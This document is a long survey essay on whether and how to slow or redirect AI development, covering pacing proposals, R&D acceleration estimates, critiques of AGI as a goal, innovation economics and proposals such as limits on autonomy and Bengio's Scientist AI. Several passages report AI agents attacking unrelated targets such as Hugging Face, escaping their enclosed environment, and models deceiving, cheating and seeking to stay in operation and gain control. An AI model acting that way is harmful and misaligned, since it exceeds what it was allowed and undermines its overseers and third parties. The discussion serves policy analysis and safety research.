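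The call not to create mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves.

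Mirror bacteria were fairly easy to give up. They were at least a decade away, no industry depended on them, and researchers could keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The bacteria would also have endangered whoever built them. Conditions for restraint have rarely been better, but two years of restraint prove little because nobody could have made the bacteria in that time anyway.

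The inevitability claim is false as a general law. People have left feasible things undone for long periods, including things that others wanted. Still, a technology tends to be hard to hold back once it is possible and profitable and a rival can work on it unseen. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation helps determine where that is.

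Grace had used this kind of history in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She complained that people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown as impossible without seriously working out what it would take. She listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or abandoned, including human cloning, nuclear power and a vaccine against group A streptococcus. US regulators barred human trials of that vaccine for about three decades, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year. These examples show that societies can hold back even very useful technologies, often without a treaty. The vaccine case also shows that restraint can be a terrible mistake. Grace claimed only that slowing AI deserves the same serious attention as other ways of making it safe, and the biological cases are enough to support that.

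### Amodei's middle course

In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic took up the idea. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing across the industry, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because of early recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

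He rejected an outright stop because it would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but he also called building too fast reckless. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so safety researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. The objection that waiting saves nobody if the time is wasted therefore doesn't apply, as long as the companies spend that time on safety.

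His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination as possible with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf, which is hard to reconcile with the view that technology advances whatever people decide.

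Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation with five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
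- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or even an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
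- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would hold back models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

To pace AI development, Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap is cruder, but an auditor can check it by counting the computing power used. A threshold requires somebody to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the payoff example shows that how well an agreement works depends on each side's view of the other.

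As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each of its own models that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

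### Does it help to lead?

Amodei defends taking part at all with a version of the careful-leader claim, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

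In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing to the top, Anthropic leads others to race to superintelligence as well, and that even its best practices fall far short of what the danger requires. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, supposed that things go well with 80% probability if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if a rival does. Suppose also that Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first if it stays in the race. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% if it stays and 60% if it leaves, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers the chance of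 a good outcome by ten percentage points whoever wins, staying has no advantage. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a company that benefits from staying in the race is badly placed to estimate them.

### How much time the delay buys

The pace of the race is a little better documented. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR studied internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

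The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

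In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimated how much researchers' labour would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. She settled on roughly ten, because good ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve. The result depends on a very simple model, but it explains why even a doubling alarmed her. A doubling also matters for any agreement to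 restrain AI development, because a cheater would get twice as far before anyone noticed.

Critics asked what Anthropic's own steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effects. The estimated median delay to dangerous capabilities from the six-week pause in pretraining is only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait does more because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone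 the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Forecasts like these can easily be wrong by a large factor, but it is believable that slowing one training run matters less than limiting what new models do for research. Delay was also only part of the purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that benefit won't appear in a forecast of when capabilities arrive.

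In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scornful of Amodei's 14-day waits. He assumed that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where people lose control, so six waits would give humanity 84 extra days of life. He objected even more to Amodei's refusal to adopt longer waits unless competitors do the same. He wrote that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

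That principle is hard to dispute if stopping causes a delay, but the replacement claim is that it doesn't. According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped and nobody followed, the world might gain a few months' delay but lose a comparatively careful developer. A lone stop is worth much more if it changes what others do, which is why Häggström's side of the debate calls its position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

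Some evidence suggests that rivals don't always press on. Parekh notes that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Its leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence but didn't say who would enforce them. But rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that company leaders also signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, which would be a problem even if the leaders were all sincere.

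### China and the case for a pause

US law cannot reach rival AI projects in China. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead those projects. If they slowed more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the risks that US companies avoid and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. Even with a better model, a country needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones. He also finds it contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing.

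Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has more room to slow AI development than the commonly cited lead of a few months suggests. The country has about nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading US laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep up. A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model weights, and slowing down would give companies time to protect them. This argument assumes that export controls on chips keep working.

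Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. The group's more radical plan is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan allows for the possibility that China will build it anyway, but uses negotiation to find out. Amodei's narrower course makes sense if safety researchers need only the year or two he hopes for, but Lifland's group doubts that they are that close.

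## The case for starting from needs

Amodei and most of his critics disagree about how fast to approach very capable AI. Other researchers object to making AGI the goal at all. They think a research programme should set itself a specific goal and justify it by the scientific, engineering or social need it would serve, and that AGI is neither specific nor justified in this way.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though all six exist without it.

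1. *Illusion of consensus.* People who use the same word seem to share a goal when they don't. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The researcher François Chollet says it will have arrived when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people but impossible for AI. A system might meet one definition and fail the other.
2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute. One team presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether this resembled the human faculty.
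3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers treat a choice between values as a technical matter. Some have proposed measures of "universal intelligence", for example, although any measure of intelligence, like any measure of health, ranks some abilities above others.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt. Many compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because it brings money and reputation, even though the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.
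5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers store up by taking shortcuts. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that supposedly works in any environment has no such conditions.
6. *Normalized exclusion.* The people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a profit target leads to the most useful products, especially for minorities.

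Generality debt, the trap of postponing decisions by aiming for generality, is the one that matters most for AI scientists, since Kitano's case for them leaves the choice among needs for later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish eight meanings of "generality", including handling many tasks and coping with unfamiliar data, and complain that most papers that rely on the idea never define it. The trap is a good reason to consider the harm of postponing decisions, but it doesn't show that the harm is always too great.

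### Would a clearer definition help?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms. They say the field should pursue many goals by many routes and spread its computing power among them more evenly. They also say users, people affected by the research, data annotators and experts from other disciplines should help set the goals.

The history of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, supports the second recommendation. For decades most researchers neglected it while the industry put its money into expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written rules. A field that had backed more approaches might have discovered the value of deep learning sooner. This history is a weaker argument for starting from social needs, because Hinton kept working on neural networks largely to understand the brain. That is a respectable scientific goal,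 but it would not have ranked high among people's needs in 1985.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for dropping AGI as a goal, though they admit that defining it better may avoid some of the six traps. In 2023, for example, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels, modelled on the standard levels of automation for cars, so that people could attach specific risks to each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons for still dropping the goal. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the word now carries so much hype that a careful definition won't fix the problem. Third, if the field does want a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

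The third reason is the weakest, because "benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI. Nearly everyone who wants AGI claims to want it for that purpose, so the phrase risks the same illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope that democratic deliberation would give it a specific meaning, but that leaves open who has the authority to say what people need.

They also object mainly to vagueness, and an ambitious goal can be precise. For example, a team could aim to build a system that designs a working malaria vaccine without human help. That would be extremely hard, but everyone would know what the system was for and whether it had succeeded.

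### The Turing Trap

Some economists object to human-like AI even when it is precisely defined. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that imitating people has since become a harmful habit. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over work that people already do, from augmentation, in which it enables them to do something new. Augmentation keeps people indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains, whereas automation makes them replaceable, and they lose wages and political influence to whoever controls the machines.

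Governments could in principle tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to defend the arrangement. This is why Brynjolfsson calls their situation a trap. He compares it with free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners became powerful and did not compensate them.

He also argues that automation creates less value, and asks readers to imagine that the legendary craftsman Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and unlimited clay pots, and machines would have treated their sick by bloodletting. They would still have lived much worse than people do now, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

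This thought experiment doesn't count against AI scientists, because Daedalus automates the work of potters and shepherds but not that of inventors. If his machines had also done research, they might have replaced bloodletting with antibiotics. Brynjolfsson himself expects tools that assist invention to speed up the growth of human abilities. But his argument about bargaining power does apply to AI scientists, since the people running a laboratory needn't listen to researchers they can do without.

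Three groups still have reasons to prefer automation. Technologists find existing human skills convenient to target because people already use them, which proves that they are possible and useful. Managers can swap a machine into a single task without reorganising the business, and labour is usually their largest cost. Policymakers have made the tax system favour automation. If one company earns $1 billion with a thousand employees and another earns the same with none, the second pays no payroll taxes and has no workers paying income tax. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

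Brynjolfsson wants to remove the excess incentives for automation without slowing technology down. He concedes that systems built for one domain improve quickly but break down in unusual circumstances, where human-like intelligence does well.

### AI that makes skills more valuable

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that the direction of research matters as well as its speed, because innovations differ greatly in their worth to society, as antibiotics and dietary supplements do. He thinks companies and scientists are best placed to try out new methods, but that economy-wide incentives can push all of them in the wrong direction.

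In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this to AI. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, extending a classification that Acemoglu published with two other economists in 2025.

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
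|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain |
| Improves a machine that workers already use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Creates new tasks for workers | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A fingertip oxygen sensor replaces a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |

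The first two effects are uncertain because workers who produce more may drive down the price of what they make. Only new tasks are clearly good for workers, and they have been very common. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940.

A developer's goal can determine which type of technology results. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to work on spacecraft, which threatens hardly anyone's job because there are few spacecraft mechanics yet.

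They argue that AI suits collaboration better than automation. People won't accept a robot surgeon that occasionally fails, but a stethoscope is useful even though it doesn't catch everything. They think developers neglect collaboration partly because automation pays better and partly because an "ideological vision" of AGI dominates the field. The argument about errors weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

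There is little evidence yet that pro-worker AI raises wages. Engineers who use an AI assistant from Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, but Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on their pay. New tasks also don't necessarily help the people who need them. Since 1980, automation has mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree.

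Critics doubt that the categories are clear enough to guide anyone. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, writes that he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" means even after reading the paper that defines it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and poorly tested. It blames an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, rather than Turing.

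People can disagree about whether a technology is pro-worker, as the case of ride-hailing apps shows. The number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the apps aren't pro-worker, but someone who became a driver because of them might disagree. The categories are too loose to serve as a legal test, but they can still help a developer choose a goal by raising the question of whose skills the new ability would make more valuable and whose it would make obsolete.

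### Why competing firms choose the wrong projects

Competition can misdirect research even if nobody cares about AGI and taxes are neutral. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and an easier drug worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because vaccinated people need less treatment and a good treatment makes vaccination less urgent. Society gets 10 + 3 = 13 if the vaccine comes first and 6 + 5 = 11 if the drug does.

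Now suppose that ten firms are competing, and that:

- a single firm would take ten years on average to find the vaccine and five to find the drug;
- the inventor collects an invention's full value;
- after the first invention, all ten firms turn to the other one;
- firms discount future payoffs by 5% a year.

Working through the model with these numbers gives the following expected payoffs.

| What the firms try first | Each firm on the vaccine | Each firm on the drug |
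|---|---|---|
| All ten try the vaccine | 1.23 | – |
| Nine try the vaccine, one the drug | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| All ten try the drug | – | 1.05 |

A firm gains by switching to the drug, because it can find the drug twice as fast as the vaccine for more than half the vaccine's reward. Starting with the vaccine would make the total reward larger, but a firm has only a one-in-ten chance of winning whatever is left after the first invention. If all ten firms switch, each ends up with less than if all had stayed with the vaccine, just as the two developers in the racing game did worse by racing. A firm without rivals would start with the vaccine, since it would collect both rewards in either order.

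The distortion grows with the number of firms. Higher rewards attract more firms, so a boom makes research faster but also worse directed. Bryan and colleagues estimated the effect for COVID-19 from the projects that firms chose between January and June 2020. In their model, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had directed them for the good of society. Only a small part of that gap remained when firms could collect the full social value of their inventions. Racing therefore caused a small part of the gap, but most of it arose because vaccines are worth much more to society than to their makers.

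This research doesn't simply favour modest goals. In the example, the neglected project is the harder one, so a supporter of AI scientists could argue that companies hurrying to release products neglect slower, more valuable work. But *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) also describes the opposite distortion, in which firms take on difficult inventions because they can capture an unusually large share of the value. AI that replaces employees may be one such invention, since employers would pay a lot for it. A company might then fund a very hard project that helps its customers instead of an easy one that would help millions of people who can't pay.

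Raising the rewards for all inventions doesn't solve either problem. Stronger patents attract more firms, which makes the race worse. According to an earlier abstract of the 2017 paper, reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even do more harm than having no policy. Bryan and colleagues recommend letting rivals do research together and rewarding particular projects, for example by promising to buy a vaccine at a price based on its expected value. But whoever sets such a reward has to estimate the value of something that nobody has invented.

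### Work that markets leave undone

Some projects are valuable and feasible, but nobody can profit from them. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, explain that this is common in research because the first inventor bears the cost of an idea, while others can copy it or build on it without paying. Competition to be first can push research spending too high, but studies that account for this still find that research is worth much more to society than to those who pay for it. One estimate is that the social return is at least twice the private return.

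The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, looked for AI projects of this kind and published a collection of proposals in 2025 as *The Launch Sequence*. Its foreword gives three examples of work that markets may neglect: AI that repeats published studies to check their results, research on treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. Other proposals include a database of a million peptides, short chains of amino acids, for training AI to find new antibiotics. Several of these projects mainly need data and organisation, and none needs an AI scientist.

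The potential benefits are large. IFP cites a list by Jacob Trefethen, who funds global health research, of medical technologies that are feasible but probably won't exist within five years. They include vaccines against malaria and against tuberculosis in adults. Together they would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* promised benefits of this sort, but IFP complains that it doesn't describe the steps needed where commercial incentives are weak.

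IFP shares Amodei's enthusiasm for progress and doesn't see starting from needs as an alternative to building advanced AI. It argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters and that public money can change that order. For example, AI that finds security flaws in software does more good if defenders have it before attackers do.

Its diagnosis also shows that starting from needs can lead away from AI altogether. Scientists in the United States may wait up to 20 months for a grant, and those who lead projects spend almost half their research time on the paperwork. New drugs wait years for approval. If these are the main obstacles to a treatment, a better model won't remove them, and the money for building one might do more good if it went to a regulator.

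### What general models have overtaken

Recent AI history seems to count against building for specific needs. Engineers once made separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, but a single language model now does all three. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems made for mathematics. A year later a version of its general model, Gemini, reached gold. A funder who had paid only for specialised tools would have bought many that soon became obsolete.

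Starting from a need doesn't require building a narrow tool. A team that wants to repeat published studies can use the best general model available and work on the data and tests that the model lacks. This also reduces the generality debt, because someone has to find out whether the model works for that purpose. AlphaFold 2 shows that a specialised system can still be the right choice when the problem is well defined and the data exist.

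But somebody had to build the general model first, and it is hard to name a social need that would have justified the expense. IFP points out that Google studied language to improve its search results and sell more advertising, and that this work led to the transformer, the design behind almost all leading models. The graphics chips that train them came from video games. In both cases the developers started from a demand and the general tool was a by-product, but a committee ranking humanity's needs would not have put better advertising or faster games near the top. These examples support funding a wide variety of work, including some with no urgent purpose, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mean by pluralism. That variety may need deliberate protection, since there is some evidence that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study.

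### Disputed needs and fallible planners

People also disagree about what they need. Cheaper aircraft maintenance helps passengers but hurts mechanics. Someone who starts from needs has to decide whose needs come first, and a developer who claims to be neutral makes the same decision less openly. But people who would never agree on a complete ranking of needs can still agree that a malaria vaccine matters more than another automated marketing tool, and that is enough for many funding decisions.

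Planners may choose badly even when the need is clear. Acemoglu conceded in *Distorted Innovation* that many government attempts to pick winners have failed. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy*, a 2026 blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, objects that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions rather than on a plan made in Washington. The failed forecasts that IFP lists also show how hard prediction is. Even the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly expected nuclear energy to become cheap and widespread.

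Defenders reply that governments already influence the choice through taxes, patents and research grants, so leaving policy alone keeps their past decisions in place. Governments can also act without predicting which technology will win. Brynjolfsson prefers fairer taxes and broad support for training to rules about particular technologies, because augmentation and automation are hard to tell apart in practice. When a government promises to buy a vaccine, it specifies the result and lets companies choose the method. In 2020 the US government similarly paid for several competing COVID vaccines at once through Operation Warp Speed. These replies work best for needs with a measurable result. A government can pay for a working vaccine on delivery, but it would struggle to write a contract for "AI that makes skills more valuable".

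### Harm from the chase itself

A badly chosen goal may cause harm as well as waste opportunities. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that developers who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do. His example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but according to Newport, OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a poorly enclosed environment because it badly wanted a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence.

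This explanation is plausible but hard to verify. Newport relies partly on conversations with people connected to the companies and admits that OpenAI may also have wanted to impress investors before selling shares. A company with no interest in superintelligence might cut the same corners for money.

Newport is less convincing on feasibility. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create superintelligence, that many key innovations are still missing, and that recursive self-improvement is a "rhetorical crutch" dating from the 1960s. But METR's study of Anthropic, published two months later, suggests that AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. That makes a flat denial hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that the process will lead to superintelligence, because the gains could run out or fail to extend beyond well-defined tasks.

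Newport's warning about harm holds whether or not superintelligence is possible. If it is possible, careless attempts to build it are more dangerous than he thinks. He wants AI companies to make useful products and follow ordinary safety rules instead, which would deal with the carelessness. His proposal would do less to meet people's needs. A product can be useful to its buyers and still be the kind of automation Brynjolfsson warns against, and there is little profit in selling malaria vaccines to people who can't afford them.

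## The case for leaving some capabilities unbuilt

Starting from needs helps developers decide what to work on. Other writers want to decide what developers should not work on, even when engineers could build it and customers would pay for it. Some of these writers would rule out such work permanently, and others only until it is safe.

### Weizenbaum's two exclusions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to this view through his own program, ELIZA. The program, which he described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It did not understand what they typed, yet his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Weizenbaum was appalled when some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might one day treat hundreds of patients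 an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described two kinds of computer application that people should avoid, or at least approach with great caution.

In the first kind, a computer takes over a human function that involves respect, understanding or love, such as psychotherapy or judging. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum's reply did not depend on how accurate the computer was. He granted that it might well reach the correct verdict in some cases, but argued that it could do so only on a basis no human being should accept, because it has never lived a human life.

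The second kind of application has irreversible side effects that are not entirely foreseeable. Weizenbaum thought nobody should pursue one unless it met a pressing human need that people couldn't readily meet in another way. He applied this test to automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was funding. He expected the machines to be so expensive that only governments and a few large companies could own them, and he feared they would make it much easier to monitor conversations.

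He was right that speech recognition helps with surveillance. But it became cheap, and it now provides captions for deaf people and takes dictation from people who can't use their hands. Even a careful critic can misjudge what would be lost by leaving a capability unbuilt. The test is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. King accepts that burden when he argues that human needs justify building AI scientists.

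Weizenbaum's first exclusion is harder to turn into a rule about research goals. A general language model can act as a therapist even though nobody built it for that purpose, so a society that shares his objection would have to restrict that use rather than the research.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to giving an AI agent full control, whatever its job. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides.

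| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When to take each path in the program | How each step works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a step, including the choice of tool | Which steps the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
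| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | The original request |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys and marketing, then considered how each added level of autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Even a simple processor can state falsehoods convincingly, and people may come to depend on it emotionally because it seems human. When a model can choose tools, its errors lead it to choose the wrong ones. In a multi-step agent each error can cause others, and in a fully autonomous agent nothing limits how far the results drift from what people wanted. Security changes most at the top level, where an agent that writes its own code can open a breach that no developer foresaw. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can reach, so they can block it from contacting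 outsiders.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit". The claim about benefit is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which more autonomous systems can be more helpful, more efficient and more relevant to each user. They could fairly say that systems at the fourth level, just below full autonomy, already provide most of these benefits, but they don't measure how much full autonomy adds.

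The main historical example in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is a false alarm in 1980. US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. Those computers weren't writing their own code, so they weren't fully autonomous in the paper's sense. The example supports a human check wherever the stakes are very high, at any level of autonomy.

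It has become difficult to draw a line at the top level of autonomy, because programmers now routinely use agents that write and run code, and Sakana's AI Scientist also does this. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent that runs on a sealed-off computer. But then safety depends on how well the computer is sealed, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

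### Science without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, wants to remove the goals instead. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he traced the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The resulting model behaves as if it were pursuing goals, some of which nobody specified. Staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so Bengio expects more capable systems to do both more effectively.

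*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, restrict the actions to giving probabilities, and, like a weather model, have no preference among the outcomes it predicts.

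Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory fits the data and how simple it is. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes ten more bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

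P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the evidence. The first has a weight of 0.8 and implies a 1% chance of serious harm. The second has a weight of 0.2 and implies a 60% chance. A system that used only the first theory would report a 1% risk. Scientist AI would report 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%, and a hospital with a 5% limit would not use the drug.

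Several other features should keep the system from developing goals. The training data are fixed, and the system receives no reward for what happens after it answers. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. It also treats most text as evidence about whoever wrote it. If a journal article contains the claim that a drug works, the system assumes only that someone wrote the claim, and estimates separately whether it is true.

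A forecast can still influence events, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system make some forecasts on the assumption that nobody will see them, and use a second copy to judge whether releasing the answer might do harm.

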